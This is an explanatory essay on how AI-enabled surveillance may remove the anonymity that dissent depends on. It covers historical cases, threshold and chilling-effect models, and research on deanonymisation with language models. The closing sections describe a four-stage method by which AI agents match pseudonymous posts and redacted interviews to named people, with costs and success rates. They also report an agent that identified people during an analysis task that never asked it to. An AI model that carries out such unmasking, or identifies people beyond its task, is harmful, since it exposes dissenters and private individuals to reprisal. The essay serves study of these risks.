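# Whether AI-enabled surveillance removes the anonymity that dissent depends on

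## Anonymous channels and how dissent has used them

An anonymous channel is a way to pay, speak, meet or move that leaves no record tied to a person's name. People who oppose governments, employers or local majorities have relied on such channels for centuries. They have collected money in cash, gathered in crowds too large to list, printed unsigned pamphlets and kept membership rolls out of official hands. Card payments, phones, cameras and online accounts have now replaced many of these channels with named records, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made those records much easier to search. Some writers on civil liberties conclude that dissent is losing a protection it depends on, and that the public is losing a check on its rulers. Others doubt that the protection ever mattered so much, since many of the best-known protesters gave their names, and they add that anonymity also shelters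 criminals.

### Terms

Someone who drops coins into a street musician's hat is fully anonymous because nobody records a name. Pseudonymity is weaker because it means acting under a stable name that the public cannot connect to a legal identity, like a restaurant reviewer who posts under one username for ten years. Readers can judge her by her past reviews, and the website may well have an email address that leads to her.

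The anonymity set is the group of people among whom an observer cannot tell who acted. If somebody leaves a dirty mug in the sink of an office where twelve people work, the anonymity set is twelve. It shrinks to three once a colleague remembers that nine were travelling that day. Deanonymisation, which means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record to a named person, often works by ruling people out like this.

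Practical obscurity is the protection people have when anyone can be identified but identifying everyone would take too much work. Anyone could learn where a train passenger lives by following her home, but nobody can follow every passenger. Much of the anonymity of ordinary life has probably been of this kind, and it can disappear without any change in the law if identifying people becomes easy.

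A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful acts because they fear surveillance or punishment. For example, an employee may agree with a trade union's post but not "like" it in case her manager sees. Chilling effects are hard to measure because there is usually no record of what people decided not to do.

### Cash

In December 1955 police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, and the city's black residents stopped riding the buses for more than a year. The Montgomery Improvement Association, led by the young minister Martin Luther King Jr., replaced the buses with a carpool of 325 private cars, which needed money for petrol, drivers and repairs.

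Marshall (2022), in *Nourishing the Movement*, describes one source of that money. Georgia Gilmore, a cook at a downtown cafeteria, collected $14 at the first mass meeting, bought chicken, lettuce and bread with it, and sold sandwiches at the next. She then organized maids, cooks and other service workers into a group she called the Club from Nowhere. Members cooked meals and baked pies and cakes, and sold them to black and white customers around the city. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Georgia Gilmore* lists beauty shops, laundries and cabstands among the places where they sold food.

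A customer paid a member in cash for a slice of pie. The member passed the money to Gilmore, who put it into the collection at the mass meeting, and the MIA's secretary made out a receipt to the Club from Nowhere. Nobody along the way had reason to write down who had bought the pie or who had baked it. No formal list of members exists, and Gilmore was the only official officer. In 2005 her son could recall four other members, but Marshall could not identify them from census records and directories. The arrangement also protected buyers, since a white sympathiser could support the boycott by buying a cake without getting into a quarrel with the neighbours.

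The members had reason to hide. Gilmore remembered police sitting at the front of the mass meetings and writing down participants' names. The food historian John T. Edge explains in WHYY's *Meet the fearless cook who secretly fed — and funded* that employers might have fired the women and landlords might have evicted them. Gilmore, the one publicly known member, lost her cafeteria job, though Marshall leaves open whether her employers dismissed her or she quit first. By then she had also testified in court about her treatment on the buses, so the club alone cannot account for the loss.

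The importance of the anonymous cash is uncertain because estimates of the amount disagree. The Encyclopedia of Alabama gives $100 to $150 at each Monday meeting, and Atlas Obscura gives $125 to $200 a week. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Interview with Georgia Teresa Gilmore*, recorded in 1986, Gilmore remembered $500 or $600 a week. The MIA's accounts, which Marshall cites, put transport costs at $11,432 for the six and a half weeks to 15 December 1956, or nearly $1,800 a week. The club would have covered about a tenth of that on the lower estimates and about a third on Gilmore's. Either sum was a real help but left most of the bill to other donors.

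### The crowd

The size of a crowd makes its members hard to identify, as it did at the Boston Tea Party. On the night of 16 December 1773, colonists protesting against British tea policy boarded ships in Boston harbour and threw the East India Company's tea into the water. The Boston Tea Party Ships & Museum estimates that hundreds took part while thousands watched, but it lists only 116 documented participants. John Adams, later president of the United States, said he did not know who any of them were. Oswald (2023), in *Researching for the Boston Tea Party Descendants Program*, points out that the organisers made no list of participants, and the men kept silent to protect each other from British retaliation.

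The Bostonians who took part in the Tea Party were protected by disguises as well as by the size of the crowd. Many governments now restrict disguises at demonstrations. The royal governor, Thomas Hutchinson, had no police force, no detectives and no way to keep a witness safe. Thousands of people had seen something, but he lacked the means to question them, which made this a nearly pure case of practical obscurity.

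A crowd's anonymity can shift punishment from individuals to everyone around them. In February 1774 the British government's two senior law officers advised that several named Bostonians had likely committed high treason, a capital crime, according to Boston 1775's *Ripples from the Boston Tea Party in 1774* (2021). Their advice concerned large public meetings and an attack on a merchant family's warehouse, both shortly before the tea was thrown overboard. Parliament then closed Boston's port until the town paid for the tea, which punished many people who had never gone near the ships.

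Fear of the Crown does not explain all of the silence, however. According to the museum, many participants kept the secret until they died, which for the longest-lived was decades after independence had ended any danger of a British trial.

### Unsigned writing

Much of the early American history of unsigned writing appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's (1995) opinions in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*. Justice Clarence Thomas described the 1735 trial of John Peter Zenger, a New York printer. The governor could not discover who had written published attacks on him, so he prosecuted Zenger for seditious libel, the crime of bringing the authorities into disrepute. The jury refused to convict. The case suggests that the writers would have risked prosecution if they had signed their names, and that when writers stay anonymous, the risk can shift to someone who can be identified, such as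 their printer.

By 1787, when Americans were debating whether to ratify their Constitution, political writers customarily used false names. Thomas found only two major essays from that debate that seem to have been published under real names. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote the Federalist Papers as "Publius", though they had little reason to fear prison for it. Writers sometimes hide their names so that readers will weigh the argument before the person. Powerful people used false names too. In 1784 William Livingston, the sitting governor of New Jersey, wrote as "Scipio" and accused a state officer of stealing or losing public funds. The officer demanded his name, and Livingston answered with four articles on the liberty of the press.

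In the Soviet Union, where the danger was much plainer, people typed and passed on writing outside the state's censorship. This writing was called samizdat, Russian for self-publishing. Its best-known periodical, the *Chronicle of Current Events*, reported on human rights from April 1968. *The "Chronicle" in Russian*, from A Chronicle of Current Events, describes how it was copied. The editors stayed anonymous and printed no postal address. They and their assistants typed one top copy and five carbon copies. Each copy went to a trusted person who did the same, so three rounds of typing could yield 6, then 36, then 216 copies. A typist needed to know only one supplier and a handful of recipients, which limited what any single arrest could reveal.

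Investigators traced samizdat back through the people who had passed it on. The Wende Museum's *Samizdat*, a chapter on the Jewish emigration movement, records that interrogators routinely asked who had supplied a text, who had taken it and who had prepared it. Officers harassed people at every stage, even over Hebrew grammar exercises. Anonymity therefore failed often, but each link took time to trace. Authors who signed their work could save the police that effort. In 1975 a court sentenced Anatoly Marchenko, who wrote under his own name, to four years of banishment, as Time's *Samizdat West* reported. He had served earlier terms, so his signature was only one reason the authorities knew him.

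Margaret McIntyre, whose case the Supreme Court decided in 1995, risked much less. She had handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some without her name, and the state fined her $100 under a law that required the author's name and address on election literature. The Court struck down the law as it applied to her and called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". It relied partly on a 1960 ruling about handbills urging a boycott of Los Angeles merchants accused of discriminatory hiring. In that ruling, Justice Hugo Black wrote that persecuted groups could at times criticise oppression "either anonymously or not at all".

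Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out in dissent that little would have happened to McIntyre had she signed every leaflet. She had put her name on some of them and meant to put it on all of them, and nothing in the record suggested that she feared reprisals. He thought that unsigned campaigning makes lying easier, noted that every state except California had a similar law, and proposed to exempt only those who could show a real prospect of threats or harassment. However, a lone writer would usually have to come forward to claim that exemption. McIntyre won a legal right to anonymity, but her case is weak evidence that dissenters need it.

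### Private association

The evidence that dissenters needed anonymity is much stronger in the U.S. Supreme Court's *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the country's leading civil rights organisation, from the state. His complaints included its support for the Montgomery boycott. A state court ordered the association to hand over its records, including the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. The association handed over nearly everything else, including its business records, the names of its directors and officers, its number of members and the amount of their dues, but it withheld the names of ordinary members. The court fined it $100,000.

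The NAACP had shown, and Alabama did not dispute, that ordinary members had faced economic reprisals, lost jobs and threats of physical force when their membership was exposed. Its lawyers argued in the Legal Defense Fund's *NAACP v. Alabama Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that elected officials as well as private citizens were putting such pressure on supporters of desegregation. Alabama replied that any harm would come from private people, for whom the state was not responsible. The justices rejected this argument because the private retaliation could begin only after the state had forced the NAACP to disclose the names. They expected disclosure to make members leave and discourage others from joining, which is now called a chilling effect. They also found that the membership list had no real bearing on whether the NAACP was doing business in the state without registering, which was what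 Alabama said it wanted to learn.

The protection had limits. The justices left in place a 1928 decision that let New York demand the Ku Klux Klan's membership list, reasoning that the Klan practised unlawful intimidation and violence. They threw out the fine but declined to rule on the order that barred the NAACP from operating in Alabama, so its members stayed anonymous but the organisation remained shut there.

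### Resistance under one's own name

Much of the most effective dissent was deliberately public, including the Montgomery boycott itself. About 5,000 people came to the first mass meeting although, as Gilmore recalled, they feared arrest for attending. In February 1956 the county indicted King and 89 others under a 1921 law against boycotts. Thirty-one witnesses, including Gilmore, then testified in open court about their treatment on the buses. She told the court that when the company counted its fares, "they don't know if it is colored money or white money."

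King later made openness a principle, writing in his 1963 letter from the Birmingham jail that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so openly and accept the penalty. Openness has several advantages, most of which an anonymous movement gives up. Accepting punishment in public proves sincerity in a way that an unsigned leaflet cannot, and forces the authorities to be seen jailing ministers and cooks. Neighbours also learn who has already joined, which can bring in more of them.

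Open and hidden resistance often worked together, though. Gilmore represented the club publicly while the other women stayed anonymous, and the NAACP named its officers but shielded its members. In Gilmore's account, the division depended on income, as people with independent earnings "could afford to stick out their necks more than others". If that is typical, losing anonymity would drive away the poorer and more exposed supporters first, and might leave the named leaders with fewer people behind them. How far a higher risk of identification keeps people at home is partly a quantitative question, which four American cases and one Soviet case cannot settle.

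### The thesis in five claims

The argument that AI-enabled surveillance endangers dissent, and with it a check on power, depends on five separate claims, some supported by much more evidence than others.

1. **Resistance has used anonymous channels.** The cases above establish this for cash, crowds, unsigned writing and private association. They are famous cases, and nobody has drawn them at random, so they say little about how often dissent took this form.

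2. **Resistance needed those channels.** This is a claim about what would have happened without them. The NAACP's record of reprisals supports it directly. McIntyre's leaflets and the signed testimony in Montgomery count against a strong version of it, in which dissent fails once people must give their names. A weaker version, in which fewer people take part and the most vulnerable drop out, survives both. If even that is false, the remaining claims describe a loss of privacy, which may be bad for other reasons, without the loss of a check on rulers.

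3. **Payments, movement and access now leave named records.** Gladstein (2021), in *Financial Freedom and Privacy in the Post-Cash World*, makes this case for money. Gladstein works for the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, and uses a donation to a community collection box as the example of a fully anonymous payment. A 2019 survey that he cites found that Americans still used cash for 26 percent of their daily transactions, a share that had fallen over the previous two years. Banks and payment companies hold records of most of the rest, and Russian prosecutors have already charged opposition donors on the strength of such records. Travel, phones and online accounts need evidence of their own.

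4. **AI makes those records usable against many people cheaply.** A named record in an archive does little harm if nobody has time to read it. Gladstein argues that the algorithms needed to make sense of hundreds of millions of payments did not exist in the early days of digital money and do now. Whether this gives a state what it wants depends on how often the systems are right, what they cost to run, and how many officials it takes to act on the results.

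5. **Substitutes and other checks on rulers do not make up the loss.** Encrypted messages and digital cash may replace some of the old channels, and elections, courts and a free press restrain governments whether or not protesters can hide. In 1958 it was a court that kept the names of the NAACP's members from Alabama's attorney general. The editors of the *Chronicle of Current Events* had no such court to turn to, so the answer may well differ between democracies and dictatorships.

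## How the risk of being identified changes the decision to dissent

Georgia Gilmore thought that people with independent earnings could take risks that others could not. The decision to dissent depends not only on what a person stands to lose but also on how many people she expects to join her, since police can pick out one protester among ten far more easily than one among ten thousand. Each person's choice affects everyone else's, so a small rise in the risk of identification can empty a square or have no effect.

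### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the group that would have to join before she did. At that point, the benefits of joining start to seem greater to her than the costs. One of the costs is arrest, which becomes less likely for each rioter as the riot grows. He expected the same pattern in other collective action, such as strikes, where teachers without tenure should have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

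Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. Another will join once one person has started, a third once two have, and so on up to somebody with a threshold of 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins him, and the riot grows until it includes all 100. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first man still breaks his window, but nobody joins him. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

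Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r has joined at one moment, then a share F(r) will have joined at the next, and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r.

Suppose that new cameras double everyone's threshold. The thresholds now run 0, 2, 4 and so on, so nobody joins the first person, and the riot shrinks from 100 people to one. But Granovetter's crowd is unusually fragile, because each person joins only if the one before them does. If the crowd had twenty people with a threshold of 0 and eighty with thresholds from 1 to 80, all 100 would join before the doubling and 39 would join after it.

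The model is hard to test because nobody can see thresholds in advance. The critical essay *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) describes cascade models as one of the strongest currents in the debate over the Arab Spring uprisings. Part of their appeal may be that a theorist can always find thresholds that fit once an uprising has succeeded or failed. The model is better evidence that identification could matter a great deal than that it did matter in any particular case.

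### Hidden opposition

People who share a grievance may not know how many others share it. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguished the political preference someone would reveal in a secret ballot from the one she declares in public, and called the mismatch preference falsification. In his model, a person declaring a position weighs the rewards and punishments that follow from being known to hold it (reputation) and the discomfort of pretending (integrity). She ignores her effect on who governs, because one voice among millions hardly changes it.

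As the opposition seems to grow, siding with it does less damage to a person's reputation. The people who most dislike the government side with the opposition first, which makes it look larger, and others follow. A widely hated government can therefore look secure until some minor event sets off the process.

Kuran's evidence is that revolutions surprised both outside observers and their own leaders. In September 1977 the CIA judged Iran an island of stability, and sixteen months later the Shah went into exile. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from abroad, privately told his associates that the Shah would survive it. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the British ambassador reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious". Hidden opposition would explain these mistakes, but so would poor intelligence or people changing their minds during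 the crisis. Kuran studied only revolutions that nobody expected, so we cannot tell from his cases how often discontent stays hidden.

When people can dissent anonymously, concern for their reputation doesn't affect the decision. If nobody can connect a leaflet to its writer, she can't be rewarded or punished for it, so she may as well write what she thinks. Her readers learn that opposition exists but not how widespread it is, since one person could have written all the leaflets. A crowd is much harder to fake. By Kuran's reasoning, a state that identified people in crowds would do more to keep opposition hidden than one that only traced leaflets.

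### Safety in numbers

A crowd protects its members when the state can punish only some of them. Suppose that n people join a protest and the state punishes K of them, chosen at random, each of whom loses c. Each participant then has a K/n chance of punishment and an expected loss of cK/n. Someone who values joining at b will join if b is greater than cK/n, or equivalently if the crowd is larger than cK/b.

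Suppose the benefit of joining a protest (b) is 1, the harm from being punished (c) is 100, and the state can punish 50 people (K). In a crowd of 5,000, each person has a one in a hundred chance of being punished, so the expected harm is 1, the same as the benefit. Joining is therefore worthwhile only if the crowd is larger than 5,000. If the state becomes able to punish 5,000 people, the crowd must be larger than 500,000, which is more than the population of most cities.

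The quantity cK/b is a threshold in Granovetter's sense, measured as a number of people. Those who value the protest more have lower thresholds, and anyone who values it at more than 100 would protest alone. A hundredfold rise in K multiplies everyone else's threshold by a hundred.

### Naming people and punishing them

K is the number of people the state can identify or the number it has the resources to punish, whichever is smaller. Better identification raises only the number it can identify. A government that can name all 5,000 people in a square but has judges and cells for 50 will still jail only 50, and the crowd needed for people to feel safe will still be 5,000. Identifying someone takes far fewer resources than trying and imprisoning her, so for serious penalties the capacity of the courts may well be the lower limit.

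Penalties that are easy to impose loosen that limit. The crowd size needed depends on c and K only through their product, so a mild penalty for many people can deter as well as a harsh one for a few. In these examples, b is 1.

| Loss to each person punished (c) | People the state can punish (K) | Crowd must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
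| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

In this model, a penalty worth less than b deters nobody, however widely the state applies it. Above that level, the state can use fines and frozen bank accounts to punish thousands of people without trying each one. Public shaming may cost it even less. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, a July 2026 essay on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier, describes a Chinese man, Lao Duan, whom the authorities had blacklisted over unpaid loans. When he visited Beijing, a surveillance system recognised him at an intersection and displayed his face, name and citizen number on an electronic billboard. The same system would work on a protester. A state can also leave the punishment to others. Alabama did not need to jail NAACP members, because employers and neighbours were ready to punish anyone whose membership became known.

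Identifying everyone present also lets a state punish in an announced order instead of at random. It can publish a list of names and promise to jail the fifty highest on the list who come. The first fifty people would certainly be jailed if they came, so they stay at home. The next fifty realize that they are now first in line and stay at home too. The same reasoning applies down the list until nobody comes, although the state still has only fifty cells. Few real crowds would reason through so many steps. The threat also fails if the fifty people at the top are willing to go to jail, because they fill the cells and everybody below them is safe. Accepting the penalty openly, as King urged, can therefore protect other people as well as prove sincerity.

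The formula also treats b as fixed, but protesters can change it. People who march under their own names show those watching that the cause is worth a risk, which may make joining worth more to them. Repression can also raise b by causing outrage. If the state doubles the sentence from 100 to 200 and the anger doubles b from 1 to 2, the crowd needed is still 5,000. We can learn how often outrage outweighs fear only by studying actual protests.

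The state can also adjust as it goes, as it does in the model in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025). Each person in the model has a desired level of dissent and a degree of boldness. The state decides how much dissent to tolerate, how closely to watch and how severely to punish, and it notices loud dissent more easily than quiet dissent. When surveillance is patchy and penalties grow with the offence, people with mild complaints voice them in full because the risk and the penalty are both small, while harsher critics tone themselves down. Under perfect surveillance, the state detects even mild dissent, so anyone whose boldness is lower than the severity of punishment expresses no more dissent than the state tolerates.

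In this model, an authority can always silence everyone by tolerating no dissent, detecting all of it, and threatening a punishment that outweighs even the boldest person's wish to speak. It then never has to punish anybody, provided that people believe the threat. A government with little prison capacity might struggle to convince them.

Few governments could introduce such a policy overnight, so the simulations by Daymude and colleagues start from a moderate one. The authority faces 100,000 people, makes small random changes and keeps those that lower its costs. In one run, punishing nearly everyone cost too much, so the authority came to tolerate all dissent by about round 250, with each round representing days to weeks. Over some 500 rounds, it then lowered its tolerance again and raised surveillance and severity, and people began to censor themselves. Across many runs, a population willing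 to endure punishment early on could deter the authority from harsher policies. That result assumes that punishing costs the authority as much as it hurts the person punished. Frozen accounts and billboards cost far less than that, so early defiance would probably be much less effective at deterring a state that had them.

### Reading under surveillance

These models assume that people notice surveillance and change what they do, but American courts have been sceptical. In 1972 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the army's collection of data on civilians, holding that a subjective "chill" was no substitute for a specific harm, and in 2013 it rejected a similar claim as "too speculative". These later plaintiffs could show little more than their own fear, whereas the NAACP had shown that members lost their jobs.

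Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for evidence in Wikipedia's traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the U.S. National Security Agency was collecting online communications on a huge scale. He counted monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all, for 48 English articles that matched a government list of terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, and measured the jump between them.

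Views immediately fell by more than 30 percent. The drop was just under 25 percent when Penney excluded the article on Hamas, which had drawn huge numbers of readers because of fighting in Gaza. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15 percent at the same point, so a general decline cannot explain about ten percentage points of the drop.

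How much of the rest was due to fear depends on the comparison. Penney had no true control group because the news reached everyone, so he compared the thirty most sensitive terrorism articles with about two dozen on domestic security agencies. In one analysis, views of the terrorism articles fell by 26 percent and views of the agency articles by 19 percent, though the second fall was not statistically significant. After he corrected for the similarity between neighbouring months, the falls were 25 and 7 percent. The fall for the terrorism articles was therefore between 7 and 18 percentage points larger.

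The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised the careful analysis but noted that the data covered only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. This weakens the comparison with Wikipedia's total traffic, which Penney counted across all platforms, but matters less for the comparison with the agency articles, whose readers were presumably moving to phones too. Penney's survey of 415 people is less persuasive than he suggests. He asked how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring the internet, and the average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly on the unlikely side.

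Other researchers found smaller or shorter effects. Penney reports that Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker measured a 5 percent drop in Google searches for sensitive terms after the same leaks. Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and use of the anonymity browser Tor, and found that people's new privacy habits faded quickly. The evidence supports a real but modest effect, though its duration is disputed. There was no sign of anyone being prosecuted for reading an encyclopedia, yet some readers apparently stayed away because they did not want to be labelled or recorded. A state may therefore deter people from lawful acts without punishing anyone for them.

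### Speech, association and trust

People who are targets of surveillance describe much larger changes. In the ASIS International opinion article *Does Government Facial Recognition Threaten Free Speech and Right to Protest?*, the lawyer Mukund Rathi describes a 2013 report from the City University of New York's law school on police surveillance of Muslims. Many students said they were unwilling to protest against the police. Many people stopped using the word "jihad", which means "striving" in Arabic. A Brooklyn imam said that worshippers chose to pray at home because of the police camera outside the mosque. Rathi works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for a ban on government facial recognition. Reports like this one cannot measure what share of a community changed its behaviour, but they do show that the losses extend beyond speech to worship and friendship, which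 page views could not reveal.

Fear of surveillance can also affect people who are not being watched. Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, in *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’*, interviewed people in Zimbabwe who had been targets of state surveillance, and argue that chilling effects include harms that discussions of privacy tend to miss. They count people who only believe they are being watched among those affected. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, found common themes in the consequences people described in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Interviews can show how fear affects a person but are a poor guide to how common it is. They may also miss the people most affected, since someone who has given up politics altogether is harder to find and has less reason to talk.

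Daymude and colleagues cite a study of Twitter users in Hong Kong, which found that after a new national security law, users deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from sensitive subjects. The law made punishment harsher as well as more likely, so the study cannot show how much of this change came from fear of being identified and how much from fear of a harsher sentence.

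The best evidence on long-run effects comes from East Germany, where about one person in a hundred informed for the Stasi, the secret police, in the 1980s. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2019), Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch studied whether places with more informers still differed from others after reunification in 1990. Simply comparing places with more and fewer informers would mislead if the Stasi had recruited most heavily where people were already discontented. The central government made nearly all policy, but each Stasi district office decided how heavily to watch its own territory. Informer density therefore changed sharply at district borders, so they compared counties on either side. They also used informer density in the rest of each district to isolate the part of a county's density that came from the district office's strategy.

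They compared places whose informer density differed by one standard deviation, a little over a third of the average density. In the more heavily watched places, trust in strangers was a tenth of a standard deviation lower, monthly income was 84 euros lower, and people spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. They were also less interested in politics and less inclined to vote. An earlier version, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), also reported less social activity. The effects on politics look small. IZA's *The long shadow of Stasi spying*, a summary of the first version, estimated that turnout would have been 1.8 percentage points higher with no spying at all. The border comparison makes it plausible that spying caused these differences, unless the districts also differed in some other way that mattered. East Germans still protested in large numbers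 in 1989 despite the informers.

It is unclear how far the East German result applies to AI surveillance. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* calls the Stasi's network archaic beside systems that can read messages and follow movements without human analysts. It draws on a new book by Penney, who argues that surveillance, personalised enforcement, uncertainty and authority each add to the chilling effect. The essay presents an argument but no new measurements. Because Stasi informers were friends, neighbours and colleagues, East Germans also became less able to rely on such people. An AI system that uses cameras and software instead of informers might therefore do less harm to trust between neighbours than the Stasi did, yet watch many more people and frighten more of them out of protesting.

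## How AI links scattered records to a named person

Before a state can punish a dissenter, it has to identify her, and a few ordinary facts may be enough. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) summarises the best-known results. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, date of birth and sex together are unique for 87 percent of Americans. This is plausible, since 80 birth years, 365 birthdays and two sexes give about 58,000 combinations. In a postcode with 8,000 residents, only about one person in eight would share a combination with a neighbour. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four known times and places are enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Someone who had seen a colleague at a bakery, a clinic, a school gate and a bar could probably find her phone in such a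 set and learn everywhere else it had been.

Both findings are more than ten years old, yet people kept posting under usernames without much trouble. Matching worked well only on data already organized in columns. To identify the writer of a forum post, somebody had to read it, guess the writer's job and town, and check each guess. Skilled investigators did this for important targets, and practical obscurity protected everyone else.

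Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can do much of this linking. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a famous attack on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. In the hardest version, they took two of a user's ratings, made the stars and dates slightly inexact, and tried to find that user among 1,000 anonymous rating histories. A method specialists had built for this task succeeded 56 to 60 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, working from instructions in plain English, succeeded 79 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 succeeded 53 percent of the time. With eight ratings, all of them succeeded at least 97 percent of the time. The AI models could be used without a specialist, though they were not reliably better than the specialists' method.

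### From unsigned posts to a name

Lermen and colleagues built a method for ordinary text. Suppose a nurse complains about her hospital under a username, and an investigator wants to match her account to one of thousands of named profiles. The method has four stages:

1. Extract. A language model reads all her posts and writes a short profile from the clues: night shifts, a move from Leeds, an interest in beekeeping.
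2. Search. Software converts every profile into a list of numbers, so that profiles with similar meanings get similar numbers, and picks out the closest candidates. The shortlist had 15 or 100 names, depending on the experiment.
3. Reason. A language model compares the shortlisted profiles with hers in detail and chooses one, or none.
4. Calibrate. Each match gets a confidence score, and the investigator throws away everything below a cut-off.

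The cut-off trades precision, the share of claimed identifications that are correct, against recall, the share of the people sought who are correctly identified. A strict cut-off yields few names, nearly all of them correct. Loosening it identifies more of the people sought but also misidentifies more people.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers skipped the separate stages and gave written profiles to an AI agent, a language model that can run its own web searches. The profiles described 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the names, links and usernames. The agent named 226 users correctly, or 67 percent, named 25 wrongly and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. When it did give a name, it was right 90 percent of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a police force could try 10,000 accounts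 for at most $40,000.

In a larger test of the four-stage method, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99 percent precision, they found 45.1 percent, or roughly 445 people. An adapted version of the older Netflix method found 0.1 percent, or one person. The search stage alone found only 4.4 percent, so most of the gain came from the model's reasoning about the shortlist.

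A harder task gave much weaker results. The researchers split Reddit users' activity between a large film forum and several smaller ones, kept only their opinions of films, and tried to match the two halves. When 99 percent of the matches they made were correct, they found 2.8 percent of the true matches. People who post more are much easier to match. When 90 percent were correct, the researchers found 3 percent of the true matches for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 percent for those who had mentioned ten or more.

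Lermen and colleagues warn that their test users were probably easier to find than careful pseudonymous ones. Someone who links to her LinkedIn page in her forum biography may never have tried to hide. The researchers think their method would identify a smaller share of people in real use but would not make wrong guesses more often.

Even with a constant rate of wrong guesses, precision depends on how many of the accounts can be matched at all. Let π be the share of accounts whose owners are in the pool of candidates. Let r be the recall, w the share of matchable accounts that get a wrong name, and f the share of unmatchable accounts that get a name anyway. Then

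precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a method correctly names half of the accounts that have a match, never gives those accounts a wrong name, and gives a wrong name to one in a thousand accounts that have no match. If every account has a match, every name it gives is correct. If a state instead runs the method on a million accounts of which only 100 have a match, it gets 50 right names and about 1,000 wrong ones, so only about 5 percent of the names are right. The state can avoid this with a stricter cut-off for accepting a match. Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 has a match, their method could keep 90 percent of its names correct and still identify about 9 percent of the accounts that have a match.

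### Interviews with the names removed

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. In the 24 where the scientist mentioned published work, Li had an AI agent search the web for the publication and rate its confidence in each candidate. The agent rated a match "very high" for seven interviews, and Li accepted six after checking them by hand. The seventh scientist's paper was apparently still in review, though the agent had found earlier papers by much the same group. Some of the six had described a dissertation, which has only one author. For the others, the author list at least narrowed the search to a few people. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

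Some interviewees had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that their institutions might forbid. Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the release. The company replied that participants had consented to the transcripts being published, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Other researchers soon got similar results. Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 of the same scientists and judged that it had named nine correctly and two wrongly. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and counted a match only if at least three of four runs named the same person. They found 43 matches (3.4 percent), with a higher rate among scientists than among other workers. Nobody outside Anthropic can check these matches against the true names, and a model could make the same mistake in three runs.

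Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews, each based on the public web pages of a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own name. The best models identified about 48 percent of these people. In six of the set-ups, only 18 to 45 percent of the names the model gave were correct, but among those it marked as high-confidence, 89 to 97 percent were. A user can therefore discard most of the errors without knowing any of the answers. Masking the names of people, places and organisations, the usual way of anonymising text, did little to prevent identification. When software did this to a sample of 143 interviews that models had already identified, at least one model still identified 85 percent of the speakers.

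AI can also identify people from old records. In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search histories without names. Ko and colleagues picked 40 histories full of repeated local and professional details, and an agent with web access made 10 identifications that the researchers could confirm from public sources. In a separate benchmark, they gave agents an ordinary analysis task without asking them to identify anybody. Claude 4.5 still linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, so an official may learn a name without asking for one.

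### One text and no search

In these experiments, the AI mostly gathered clues and looked things up. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could name the writer of a single text with no web access and no list of suspects. The main test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Who wrote each review had never been public, but one of the researchers had helped to run the conference and had ethical approval to use the names. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, named the right reviewer 55 percent of the time. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving the model a list of the conference's publicly named reviewers raised the figure to 76 percent.

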